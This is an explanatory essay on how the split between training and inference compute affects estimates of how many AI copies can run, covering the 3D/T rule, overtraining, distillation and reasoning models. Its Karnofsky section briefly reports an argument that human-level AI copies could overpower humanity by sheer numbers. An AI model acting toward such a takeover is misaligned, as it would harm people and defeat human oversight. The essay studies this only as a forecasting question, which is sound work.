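# How the split between training and inference compute changes estimates of how many AI copies can run

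## Counting copies from training compute, 2022 to 2023

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train the model by feeding it an enormous body of text, split into tokens (units of text, each roughly a short word), and adjusting the parameters so that it predicts the next token better. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions or do work. Researchers measure the computation for both in FLOP (arithmetic operations) and a computer's speed in FLOP/s (operations per second). Training and inference can run on the same chips, so when a company finishes training a model, we can estimate how many copies of it those chips could run at once.

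Forecasters estimate how many copies can run because that number determines how much AI labour exists soon after someone trains a model that can do a skilled person's job. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* describes an argument in which a laboratory builds a system as good as its best AI researchers, runs millions of instances of it, and uses their discoveries to train an even better one. The argument changes greatly if the laboratory can run only a few hundred instances. A copy here means one running stream of a model's work. Streams can be fast or slow, so a copy count means little without the number of tokens per second the forecaster assumed for each copy.

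### Karnofsky's estimate

Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argued that AI systems no smarter than people could still overpower them through sheer numbers. He assumed that a human-level model would take 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to run. The compute used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky compared this to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The estimate excludes any chips the owner might buy later. He counted each copy as one worker at human speed and gave no rate in tokens.

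Both inputs are adjusted versions of figures in a forecasting report. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation transformative AI ("TAI") would require by comparing it with the human brain. Her central estimate for the brain was about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. According to an earlier Open Philanthropy study, that speed was more likely than not enough to perform the brain's tasks, and the chance that they required more than 10²¹ FLOP/s was below 10%. Cotra multiplied her brain estimate by ten because the neural networks of 2020 seemed less sophisticated than brains, which gave 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for a TAI model.

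Karnofsky describes his 10¹⁴ as a tenth of the report's central estimate. It is a tenth of the estimate for the brain (10¹⁵), but a hundredth of the estimate for a model (10¹⁶). Using 10¹⁶ and leaving training compute unchanged reduces the count from 300 million copies to 3 million. He also says that the report's central assumptions would give a higher count than his, because they also require more compute for training. This is mostly true. Cotra's median estimates of training compute run from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on how long a stretch of work the model must complete before it gets a useful training signal. The low end gives about 30 million copies for a year, fewer than Karnofsky's count, and the high end gives 300 trillion. With a range this wide, the calculation supports little more than the conclusion that a great many copies might be able to run.

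The structure of the estimate is more robust than its numbers. Cotra calculates training compute by multiplying the compute needed to run the model for one second by the number of seconds of experience it needs in training. Dividing the result by the compute needed to run the model for one second leaves only the seconds of experience. The copy count is large because training already amounts to running a huge number of copies side by side. Her forecast centred on the 2050s no longer seems plausible, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, but the date does not affect this calculation.

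### The general rule

For language models, compute can be estimated by counting arithmetic operations, without a comparison to the brain. A model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to process a token, so running it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training uses the same forward pass, then a backward pass that works out how the parameters should change. The backward pass requires about twice as much compute because it computes two sets of derivatives, while the forward pass computes one set of outputs. Training therefore takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) calculates GPT-3's training compute this way.

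Write N for the number of parameters, D for the number of training tokens and T for the length of the training run in seconds. Then:

- training compute = 6 × N × D
- speed of the training cluster = 6 × N × D / T
- cost of running the model = 2 × N per token
- tokens per second when the cluster runs the model = (6 × N × D / T) / (2 × N) = 3 × D / T

Model size cancels out because a bigger model needs more compute per token, but training it in the same time also took a proportionally bigger cluster. That leaves the amount of text and the time the cluster took to process it, with a factor of 3 because running the model skips the backward pass. The rule is approximate because it omits some operations, including those that relate each token to earlier ones. A fuller count in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) puts the training compute of three Llama 2 models 12 to 20% above the simple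 formula, a small difference compared with the other uncertainties here.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the cluster delivers about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Running the model takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so the cluster can produce about 694,000 tokens per second. If each copy produces 50 tokens per second, the cluster can run about 13,900 copies.

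These copies run for as long as the company lets them use the cluster. Karnofsky's count differs slightly because it measures how much work copies could do with the amount of compute used in training. In the example, that compute would run 13,900 copies for 100 days, or 3,800 for a year.

The example uses 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio of DeepMind's Chinchilla. In 2022 DeepMind found that developers should double the training text whenever they double the size of the model. *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* recounts that DeepMind trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and that it outperformed the much larger GPT-3. Forecasters who know only a model's training compute use this ratio to guess how much text it was trained on.

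### Finnveden's estimate

Lukas Finnveden derived the same rule in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023) and applied it to the world's chips. He put the global stock at about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s and assumed that people would want to run human-level AI on at least a quarter of it. In his example, a developer trains a model on that quarter, 10²¹ FLOP/s, for a year, at 20 tokens per parameter. The same chips could then produce about 23 million tokens per second, or roughly 500,000 streams of 50 tokens per second.

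Redoing the calculation with the rule gives a different answer. A year (3 × 10⁷ seconds, in his rounding) at 10²¹ FLOP/s is 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, training a model with N parameters takes 120 × N² FLOP, so the model has about 16 trillion parameters and is trained on about 320 trillion tokens. Three times that number of tokens, divided by the seconds in a year, is 32 million tokens per second.

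The gap comes from utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical speed that does useful work. Finnveden charges 4 FLOP per parameter per token where the rule has 2, on the assumption that chips manage only half their rated speed. One might expect this to cancel, since he charges it to training and running alike. It doesn't, because he holds the chips fixed and lets the size of the model follow. Half the useful compute trains a model smaller by a factor of √2, on less text by the same factor, and 32 million divided by √2 is about 22 million. (The last line of his working has 1.6 × 10¹³ parameters where 1.1 × 10¹³ belongs. The larger number is what one gets with 2 FLOP, so it may be left over from an earlier draft. His answer matches the smaller one.)

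Finnveden argued that the more compute it takes to train human-level AI, the more copies will be able to run once it is trained. If training data grows in proportion to parameters, a model ten times bigger takes a hundred times more compute to train but only ten times more to run. The cluster that trained it can therefore run ten times as many copies, provided training takes equally long. By his figures, a cluster that trains a model with 10¹⁴ parameters in a year can then run it at a total of 200 million tokens per second, rising to 2 billion for a model with 10¹⁵ parameters.

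This holds for a model running on its own training cluster. On a fixed stock of chips, a bigger model produces fewer tokens per second because each token takes more compute. His figure of 23 million tokens per second is therefore a rough lower bound, since the model in his calculation is about the largest the world could train, and the same quarter of the world's chips would run any smaller model faster. The bound assumes that developers keep using as much training text as they do now. A model that learned the same things from a tenth of the text could run only a tenth as many copies on its own training cluster.

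Finnveden concluded from the size of this number that AI's early contribution to AI research would come from large quantities of mediocre thinking. There are far fewer than 23 million human AI researchers, so by the time one token is worth as much as one second of a researcher's thinking, AI research is more than fully automated. AI must therefore overtake human researchers while each token is still worth less than that.

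After OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, a reviewer returned to the post. The reviewer still thought its fundamental point was important, but said it had missed that extra inference compute can sometimes improve answers as well as produce more of them. The reviewer also noted that speeds had risen to 100 tokens per second for many leading models, and that specialised hardware could reach 1,000 at a higher cost per token. Finnveden replied that long reasoning might still count as a lot of mediocre thinking added together. The rise in speed lowers the number of copies but doesn't change their total output. A total of 23 million tokens per second is enough for 460,000 streams at 50 tokens per second, or 230,000 at 100.

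### Comparing the estimates

Jacob Steinhardt applied the calculation to GPT-3 in *What will GPT 2030 look like* (2023). He divided the model's training compute by the compute needed for one forward pass and got 900 billion tokens, three times the 300 billion OpenAI trained it on, consistent with the rule. He converted this to 3,400 years of work by assuming that humans think at 380 words per minute, or about 8 tokens per second. For a 2030 model trained with 10²⁸ FLOP, he forecast 1.8 million years, with a middle range of 400,000 to 10 million.

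| Estimate | Training compute (FLOP) | One copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | 10³⁰ | a human-speed worker, 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | about 300 million copies for a year |
| Finnveden | 3 × 10²⁸, half of it useful | 50 tokens per second | about 500,000 copies at once |
| Steinhardt, GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | about 8 tokens per second | 3,400 copies for a year |
| Steinhardt, 2030 model | 10²⁸ | about 8 tokens per second | 1.8 million copies for a year |
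| 100-billion-parameter example | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 50 tokens per second | 13,900 copies at once |

Finnveden's and Steinhardt's estimates are closer than the table suggests, because Finnveden's 23 million is equivalent to nearly 3 million copies running at 8 tokens per second. Karnofsky's estimate is the outlier. Steinhardt thought it a bit high and would have expected closer to 18 million copies for a run of 10³⁰ FLOP. The difference lies in the compute each copy needs. A Chinchilla-style model trained with 10³⁰ FLOP has about 90 trillion parameters, and running it at 8 tokens per second takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about fifteen times what Karnofsky allowed per copy.

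The reasoning still appears in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) by Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic. He repeats a definition of "powerful AI" from an earlier essay, in which the resources that trained the model "can be repurposed to run millions of instances of it", each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He gives no calculation, saying only that this matches projected cluster sizes by about 2027. If human speed is 8 tokens per second, even one million instances at 10 times human speed need about 80 million tokens per second. By the rule, a 100-day training run would have to process about 230 trillion tokens for its cluster to have that capacity, about 115 times as many as in the example above.

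### What the rule takes for granted

The rule first assumes that the whole training cluster is free to run copies when training ends. The company may well want it for training the next model or serving customers. The number of copies falls in proportion to the share of the cluster available, so a fifth of the cluster in the example runs about 2,800 copies.

It also assumes that chips work equally well for training and inference, but they often have to wait for data from memory when a model generates one token at a time. In a discussion of *How much AI inference can we do*, its author treats a FLOP-based count as an upper bound and suggests that GPT-4 on Nvidia's H100 chips might plausibly reach 15% of it. If training achieved the 50% that Finnveden assumed, the 13,900 copies in the example would fall to about 4,200.

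Estimating the number of workers also requires converting streams of tokens into workers. Steinhardt warned that a model will be worse than people at some tasks and better at others, and that a word from a model often accomplishes less than a word from a person. If a model needs many thousands of tokens for reasoning that takes a person a minute, matching one employee may take several streams. Finnveden's own thesis also implies this, at least for the early systems.

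The last assumption, that nobody has overtrained the model, comes from how Finnveden and Steinhardt estimated D. The formula 3 × D / T holds for any amount of text, but they did not know D for the future models they had in mind, so they calculated it from the training compute using Chinchilla's ratio. A developer who spends the same compute on a smaller model and more text can run more copies than Finnveden and Steinhardt would have predicted.

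## Trading training compute for cheaper copies, 2023 to 2025

Overtraining is one of several ways to exchange training compute for inference compute. Villalobos (2023), in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, surveyed them with David Atkinson for Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. For each technique they estimated how far a developer could cut one kind of compute by raising the other, with the model performing equally well. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reprints the results, in orders of magnitude:

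| Technique | How it works | Span in training | Span in inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | a smaller model learns from more text | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Pruning | the developer deletes parameters that matter little | about 1 | about 1 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | a program explores possible sequences of moves before it picks one | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | the model tries many times and a checker keeps an answer that works | 3 | 6 |
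| Repeated sampling, expensive checking | the same, where checking costs a lot | 1 | 1.45 |
| Chain of thought | the model writes out its reasoning before it answers | no estimate | no estimate |

Overtraining and pruning reduce the compute each copy needs, so more copies can run. The other techniques use more compute per copy to get better performance from a model with less training. One rule of thumb is that each technique saves about one order of magnitude of either training or inference compute, but adds somewhat more than one order of magnitude of the other. Combining techniques could save at most two to three orders of magnitude, because methods that work the same way interfere with each other. For example, overtraining and pruning both remove parameters, so a heavily overtrained model has less left to prune.

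According to the study's summary, overtraining takes two orders of magnitude more training compute to save one order of magnitude of inference compute, but in its table, 1.2 orders of magnitude save 0.7. The summary's figure is probably rounded, since the table's ratio is 1.7 to 1, or roughly 2 to 1 if extended to a full order of magnitude of savings. The table is the safer guide because the ratio gets worse beyond 0.7. The study counted only trades at a marginal rate better than 6 to 1, so saving the remaining 0.3 would take at least another 1.8 orders of magnitude of training compute, for a total of at least 3.

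The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) later checked the general rule in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, which compared models on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. A model with a tenth of the training compute of another needed 1.6 million tokens to match a score that the other reached with 111,300. MIRI calls this difference 1.4 orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders. That factor is for tokens, and if the model with less training is smaller, each of its tokens takes less compute, so the difference in inference compute is smaller.

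### Overtraining

The copy-count rule gave 13,900 copies for a model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens. A developer could use the same 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model with a fifth of the parameters on five times as many tokens. Each token would then take 4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to produce, so the same cluster could run about 69,400 copies. The copies would be somewhat weaker, but estimating how much weaker requires a formula for how performance depends on parameter count and training tokens.

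DeepMind's Chinchilla team published such a formula in 2022, fitted to more than 400 training runs. It predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from its parameters N and training tokens D. With corrected values it is:

- loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

The constant is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it is trained on more data.

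Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) made the correction in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 245 of DeepMind's results from the coloured dots in a published chart, set aside five outliers and fitted the formula again. DeepMind's values had implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, even though DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early. The new values give about 20, although for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more they are compatible with anything from 4 to 40. Besiroglu and colleagues note that Villalobos and Atkinson had used the old values.

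At the best split of a training budget, the parameter term and the text term are almost equal. Halving the parameters multiplies the parameter term by 2^0.3478, or 1.27. To restore the original loss, the text term has to fall by 29%, which takes 2.5 times as many tokens. Training half the parameters on 2.5 times the text takes only 1.26 times the compute. De Vries, using the old values in *Go smol or go home*, had put the extra compute at 20%. In the running example, the first halving gives a model with 50 billion parameters, trained on 5 trillion tokens with about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

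For the 20-billion-parameter model, the formula gives a loss of 1.980, against 1.955 for the original. This difference is more significant than it looks because most of the loss is irreducible. A developer who kept to the best ratio could reach 1.980 with about 40% of the compute, using a model of about 65 billion parameters, and the example cluster could run about 21,000 copies of it. Of the fivefold gain in copies, a factor of about 1.5 therefore comes from accepting a weaker model and the remaining factor of 3.3 from overtraining.

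The blog Educating Silicon used the corrected values to calculate how much extra training compute smaller models need to reach the same loss. The first three columns of the table below give its figures, relative to a model with the best ratio, and the last two apply the copy-count rule to them.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Copies on a fixed fleet | Copies on the cluster that trained it |
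|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.26 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 8.9 | 2.66 | 3.3 | 8.9 |
| 0.25 | 18.5 | 4.62 | 4 | 18.5 |
| 0.2 | 77 | 15.4 | 5 | 77 |

The last column assumes that every training run takes the same time, so more training compute means a bigger cluster. Under the copy-count rule, its values therefore equal those in the token column.

The number of extra copies that overtraining allows depends on how many chips are available for inference. Suppose that using 100 times as much training compute cut the inference compute needed per copy by a factor of ten. A company with a fixed fleet of inference chips could then run ten times as many copies. If the company built a cluster 100 times larger for the training run, and that cluster was available for inference afterwards, it could run 1,000 times as many. If it instead trained on its old cluster for 100 times as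 long, it could run only ten times as many. A factor of 100 in the 1,000 comes from owning more chips, so a forecaster who has already counted those chips shouldn't count them again.

Overtraining alone probably can't deliver a tenfold saving. As the model shrinks, the parameter term in its predicted loss grows until it uses up the whole loss allowance, and no amount of training text can compensate. With the corrected values, this limit is a little under 15% of the original size. Educating Silicon calculates that even reaching 15% would take almost 600,000 times the training compute. With DeepMind's old values, the limit was just under 10%, so a tenfold saving was technically possible in 2023 but required a prohibitive amount of training compute.

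The floor may be unreliable at high ratios, since DeepMind fitted the formula mostly to models with fewer than 100 tokens per parameter. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) tested higher ratios by training 47 models with between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss kept falling as the ratio rose, although only their smallest model, with 150 million parameters, went beyond 1,000. They concluded that there was no evidence for a critical size below which a small model can't catch a larger one. That seems too strong to me, because a model can keep improving forever and still never reach the loss of a particular larger model. However, they also found that formulas fitted to ordinary ratios overestimated the benefit of extra text at extreme ones, so heavy overtraining may take more compute than the table suggests.

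Real models are well within these limits. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens. Educating Silicon estimates that the 70-billion-parameter version performs like a 260-billion-parameter model trained with the best ratio of tokens to parameters, but that figure comes from looking up Llama's tokens *per parameter* in a column of total tokens. Applying the formula directly gives about 190 billion parameters, so the same inference compute can run about 2.7 times as many copies, in exchange for 1.7 times the training compute. The 8-billion-parameter version was trained at more than 90 times Chinchilla's ratio and matches a model of about 34 billion parameters, so the same inference compute can run about four times as many copies.

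In a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the chip designer Reiner Pope discussed a claim that current models may be overtrained 100-fold. If the formula still holds for these models, training on 100 times as much text per parameter cuts the compute needed to run each copy to about a quarter, at equal quality.

### Distillation

Distillation also produces a smaller model, but it uses a larger one as a teacher. At each point in an ordinary text, the teacher assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the developer trains the small model, the student, to reproduce those probabilities. The student learns which other tokens were plausible, and how plausible, as well as which token actually came next, which is all it would learn in ordinary training. The developer can then run the student without the teacher.

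Running the teacher model also takes compute. If the 100-billion-parameter model teaches a 20-billion-parameter student on 2 trillion tokens, training the student takes 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP and running the teacher over the same text takes 4 × 10²³. The total is a little over half of the compute used to train the teacher, and would occupy the example cluster for about 53 days.

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) ran the largest controlled study of distillation they knew of, with students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Students sometimes ended up better than their teachers, but making the teacher better helped only up to a point, after which the student got worse. They call this the capacity gap, and explain that a strong teacher's predictions become too hard for a weak student to imitate. A company therefore can't assume that its best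 model will make the best teacher for a model a tenth of the size.

Distillation worked better than ordinary training of the same small model when text or compute was limited and a teacher already existed or had other uses. With enough of either text or compute, ordinary training always caught up. If the developer had to train a teacher just to make one student, ordinary training was better from the start.

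For the copy count, this means that distillation reduces the compute needed to train a good small model but doesn't raise the limit on quality that overtraining runs into. However, the evidence covers loss on English web text, in models that are small by current standards. De Vries warned that two models with the same loss might still differ in what they can do. Sardana and colleagues found that loss and average test scores were closely tied, but in models of at most 6 billion parameters. A student model used for only one kind of task might also need far fewer parameters, since loss on general text reflects abilities that the task doesn't require.

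### How much to spend on each

If training and inference compute can substitute for each other, some split between them should minimize the total. Epoch AI's article on allocating compute starts by observing that the two happened to be about equal. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, had said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Developers were training models on about 10 trillion tokens, each of which took three times as much compute as a token at inference, so training a model took about as much compute as generating 30 trillion tokens.

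Epoch AI argues that one should expect this. Suppose a company uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ FLOP) for training and 100 for inference. If ten times the training compute allows a tenth of the inference compute, the company can use 10 for each and serve its users equally well with 20 zettaFLOP instead of 101.

Training and inference compute need not trade one for one. Suppose that β orders of magnitude more training compute, T, save α orders of magnitude of inference compute, I. A small step along this trade increases T in proportion to βT and reduces I in proportion to αI. Total compute is lowest where the two changes cancel, at βT = αI, so the company should put α/(α+β) of its compute into training and β/(α+β) into inference. If one order of magnitude more training compute saves two of inference, a budget of 300 zettaFLOP splits into 200 for training and 100 for inference. With the 2023 figures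 for overtraining, where 1.2 orders of magnitude more training compute save 0.7 of inference, training gets 37%. One share would be ten times the other only if the exchange rate were ten to one.

How far to overtrain depends on how much inference compute each extra unit of training compute saves, and that saving shrinks as overtraining increases. Under Epoch's condition and the corrected loss formula, a company that splits compute equally between training and inference would train a model with about 45% of the parameters of an equally good Chinchilla-style model, on about three times as much text. This takes 39% more training compute, but the same inference compute can then run 2.2 times as many copies. An equal split therefore justifies substantial overtraining, but hundredfold overtraining makes sense only if the company expects inference to use several times more compute than training.

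Epoch's main caveat is that companies may run out of ways to reduce inference compute by using more training compute. A company that has used every known method could still find that inference takes most of its compute. The argument also assumes that developers know how much demand there will be for a model, and it doesn't show how companies actually divide their compute. Even if a company uses equal compute for training and inference, the number of copies running at once depends on the period over which it spreads the inference.

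### Doubling everything

In 2025 Epoch AI used the same trade-off to model how output grows with compute. The model assumes that doubling inference compute doubles both the number of copies and the output, and that one order of magnitude of training compute can replace c orders of magnitude of inference compute, with c around 1. Output is then proportional to I × T^c, where I is inference compute and T is training compute. If c is 1, a company that doubles both gets four times the output, because it runs twice as many copies and each produces twice as much with the same compute.

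A forecaster who counts only the extra copies would miss part of the effect. The fourfold figure depends heavily on c. Overtraining alone, at 0.7 saved for 1.2 spent, gives a c of about 0.6 and a threefold increase. Epoch acknowledges that any such trade works only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude, and that output may not grow in proportion to the number of AI workers. The second concern is serious for research, where many copies may try the same ideas.

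The formula also treats T as something the company can still choose, which is true while it is planning. Sardana and colleagues calculated, using DeepMind's old values, that a developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects to process 2 trillion tokens with it would save 17% of the total compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer. This works only if the developer can predict demand before training starts. Once training ends, T has been used and the number of parameters is fixed. If demand turns out higher than expected, or the model turns out able to do AI research, the company won't have the smaller model that needs less compute to run, which it should have trained instead.

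The company can still make one, but that takes compute away from running copies. During the 53-day distillation in the earlier example, the cluster runs no copies for other work. Afterwards it runs 69,400 copies of the student instead of 13,900 of the teacher. Even if the student's tokens were worth as much as the teacher's, the company would break even only about 67 days after starting the distillation, and later if the student is worse.

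## Reasoning models and the cost of each copy, 2024 to 2026

Overtraining and distillation reduce the compute needed to generate each token, but from late 2024 developers began to use many more tokens on each task. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 with two charts showing that its accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, rose with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the compute o1 used on each problem after training. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts problems and becomes more likely to repeat what worked.

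When a model reasons for longer, the cluster still produces the same number of tokens per second, but each task uses more of them. The example cluster can run 69,400 copies of the 20-billion-parameter model at 50 tokens per second. If each task takes ten times as many tokens, those copies do only as much work as about 6,900 did before. The same cluster could instead run 13,900 copies of the 100-billion-parameter model, which would do twice as much work if they answered at the original length. The smaller model therefore saves compute only if it needs fewer than five times as many tokens per task as the larger one.

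### Ord's argument

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord works out what would happen to the number of copies if companies stopped scaling up the stage of training in which a model learns to predict text, and instead got new abilities by using 100 times as much compute on each task. Compute that would have run 100 copies would then run one. On the day the model was ready, it could take on only 1% as many tasks as a model that gained the same ability from training.

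The factor of 100 depends on the comparison. Ord's rule of thumb is that ten times the inference compute is worth about five times the training compute, so a hundredfold increase in inference compute is worth about 25 times the training compute. A developer who used 25 times the training compute at Chinchilla's ratio of data to parameters would get a model with five times the parameters, so each token would take five times as much compute. On a fixed stock of chips, this larger model could handle 20 times as many tasks as the one that reasons at length, rather than 100 times. However, training it in the same time takes a cluster 25 times as big. If the developer can run copies on all of that cluster, the larger model could handle 500 times as many tasks as the reasoning model could on the original cluster.

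Ord also considered the cost of the first human-level systems. If they cost much less than human workers, their owner could spend the large profits on renting chips to run more copies. But each tenfold increase in inference compute can make a task up to ten times as expensive, and Ord thought the first such systems might cost more than the people they match. In that case, researchers could study them and show them to world leaders before they had much effect on society.

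The copy count depends on the average compute per task, because a user can spend 1,000 times the normal compute on a hard mathematical problem and nothing extra on an easy question. If one task in 20 takes 100 times the normal compute and the others take no extra, the average task takes about six times as much. The 69,400 copies then do as much work as about 11,700 copies would if every task took the normal compute.

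Companies can also use long reasoning during training, which has the opposite effect on the copy count. In DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, for example, a neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search program called the network thousands of times to look ahead. The network played better with the search, but this took much more compute. DeepMind had the combination play 25,000 games against itself, then trained the network to predict the moves that the search favoured. The network then played better on its own, and DeepMind could add the search again and repeat the process.

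A language-model developer can generate many proofs or programs with a reasoning model, keep the ones a checker accepts, and train the next model on them. The developer runs the long reasoning once, and each later copy can do the work with fewer tokens. Ord expected this to be easiest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result.

### Which one is happening?

If new abilities depend on inference at deployment, the best results should keep requiring more tokens per task. If companies are instead training the results of long reasoning back into their models, each generation should match the last one's scores with fewer tokens. The ideal test would compare how much inference compute successive models from one company need to reach the same score. Companies rarely publish the parameter counts needed to calculate this, so the available evidence is indirect.

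In a 2026 analysis written on a MIRI fellowship, Fernando Ruiloba Portilla found that newer models score higher with the same number of tokens, and that the number of tokens at which they reach their best score has generally grown. For a fixed level of performance, the cost of running a standard set of tests fell by a median factor of 73 a year, although other averages ranged from 27 to 32,000. At the median rate, a hundredfold penalty would disappear in about 13 months. The figure includes cheaper chips and other savings, so it doesn't show how much came from training on long reasoning.

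Zhu (2026) reached a much less optimistic result in *The Price of Intelligence*, using 21,024 posted prices. The quality-adjusted price of a token fell by about half in a year, but the price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell. Zhu's and Portilla's findings may be compatible, since Portilla tracks the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu's index covers a much wider range of models on sale.

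The newest abilities most likely take a lot of compute to run at first and far less later. If so, companies might be able to run only a few copies of the first model that can do a researcher's job, even if they could run many more copies of an equally good model a year later.

### How many tokens replace training

Portilla's data also give a rough estimate of how much inference compute can replace training compute. In the GPQA Diamond comparison, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 14 times as many tokens. If they followed Chinchilla's proportions, they would have about a third as many parameters, so they would need only about 4.5 times the inference compute. The estimate is rough because each result averages the ten best models at a given level of training and token use, and those models differ in age and design.

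Individual models can differ greatly from these proportions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and the compute per token depends only on the parameters in use. The larger model took nine times as much compute to train, but it uses 5.1 billion parameters per token, compared with 3.6 billion for the smaller one. It therefore needs only about 1.4 times as much compute per token, whereas under Chinchilla's proportions it would need three times as much.

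The larger model also scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, an extra token improved the larger model's score about five times as much as the smaller model's. In every period Portilla examined, performance stopped improving beyond some number of tokens. This counts against one of Ord's examples, in which 10,000 times the inference compute raises a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to the level of one trained with 10²⁷.

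### Training a model for many attempts

If a developer knows that a model will make many attempts at each task, it should train a different model. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, calculated which one, using a method they call Train-to-Test scaling. They set two limits, with N and D as before and k for the number of attempts:

- training compute: 6 × N × D
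- inference compute: 2 × N × k, for each token position in an answer

With fixed budgets for training and inference compute, a model with half the parameters can be trained on twice as much text and make twice as many attempts at a task. The task counts as solved if any attempt is right. If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At p = 10%, 27 attempts raise the chance of success to 94%.

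Tasks vary in difficulty, though, and 27 attempts help little on a task the model almost never gets right. Roberts and colleagues therefore fitted one formula that predicts accuracy while allowing difficulty to vary, and another that extends Chinchilla's loss formula with a term for the number of attempts. They fitted both to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, tested on eight simple tasks. Under both formulas, the optimal models were far smaller and more overtrained than Chinchilla's ratio would give.

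At the largest training budget tested, 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a model with 37 million parameters did best on six of the eight tasks. That budget is enough to train it on about 115 billion tokens, or about 3,100 per parameter. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the model solved 49.9% of passages with 27 attempts at each. A 455-million-parameter model, trained at about Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters, solved 27.3% with the two attempts possible on the same inference compute.

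The other comparisons are less convincing. On five tasks, the larger model had 901 million parameters and this training budget covered only about 5 tokens per parameter, so it may have done badly partly because it was trained on too little text. On some tasks both models nearly always failed. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, they scored 0.14% and 0.07%. Overtrained models still did better after further training on three of the tasks, although the best amount of overtraining was somewhat lower.

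Roberts and colleagues have not yet tested their recommendation on large models. It also requires a way to tell which attempt is right. A program can often check code by running it, but a user who gets 27 business plans still has to choose among them.

This result also shows that counting streams can be misleading. A cluster can run 24 times as many copies of the 37-million-parameter model as of the 901-million-parameter one. If each task takes 24 times as many attempts, the cluster completes the same number of tasks per day but gets more of them right.

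### Why FLOP misjudges inference

The copy-count rule assumes that arithmetic limits how fast a model runs. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) shows why this assumption often fails, using Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. When the model reads a prompt, the rack processes many tokens in parallel, so it can fetch the parameters from memory once for the whole prompt, and arithmetic takes longer than moving the data. When the model writes, each token depends on the one before, so the rack must fetch 500 gigabytes of parameters again at every step. It must also fetch stored data about the text so far, separately for each user. Moving the data then takes longer than the arithmetic, and much of the chips' arithmetic capacity sits idle.

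All the users on a rack can share the same fetch of the parameters, so total output rises as the rack serves more users, until arithmetic speed becomes the limit. In Epoch's idealised calculation, this happens at about 870 users with 8,000-token prompts, or 130 users with 25,000-token prompts.

Sharing hardware also creates a trade-off between the speed of each copy and total output, which Erdil (2025) models in detail in *Inference Economics of Language Models*. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports test results for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system. With 1,536 requests at once, each received about 32 tokens per second. With five, each received about 161, but total output was 61 times lower. A count based on FLOP treats one copy at 160 tokens per second as equal to five at 32. Amodei's millions of instances at 10 to 100 times human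 speed could therefore need far more hardware than their total token output suggests.

Long inputs further reduce the number of copies that can run. Epoch AI estimated that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens per second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. With 128,000 tokens of input, they could generate only 500 million. At 50 tokens per second per copy, the same chips running the same model could support 400 million copies with the shorter input but only 10 million with the longer one.

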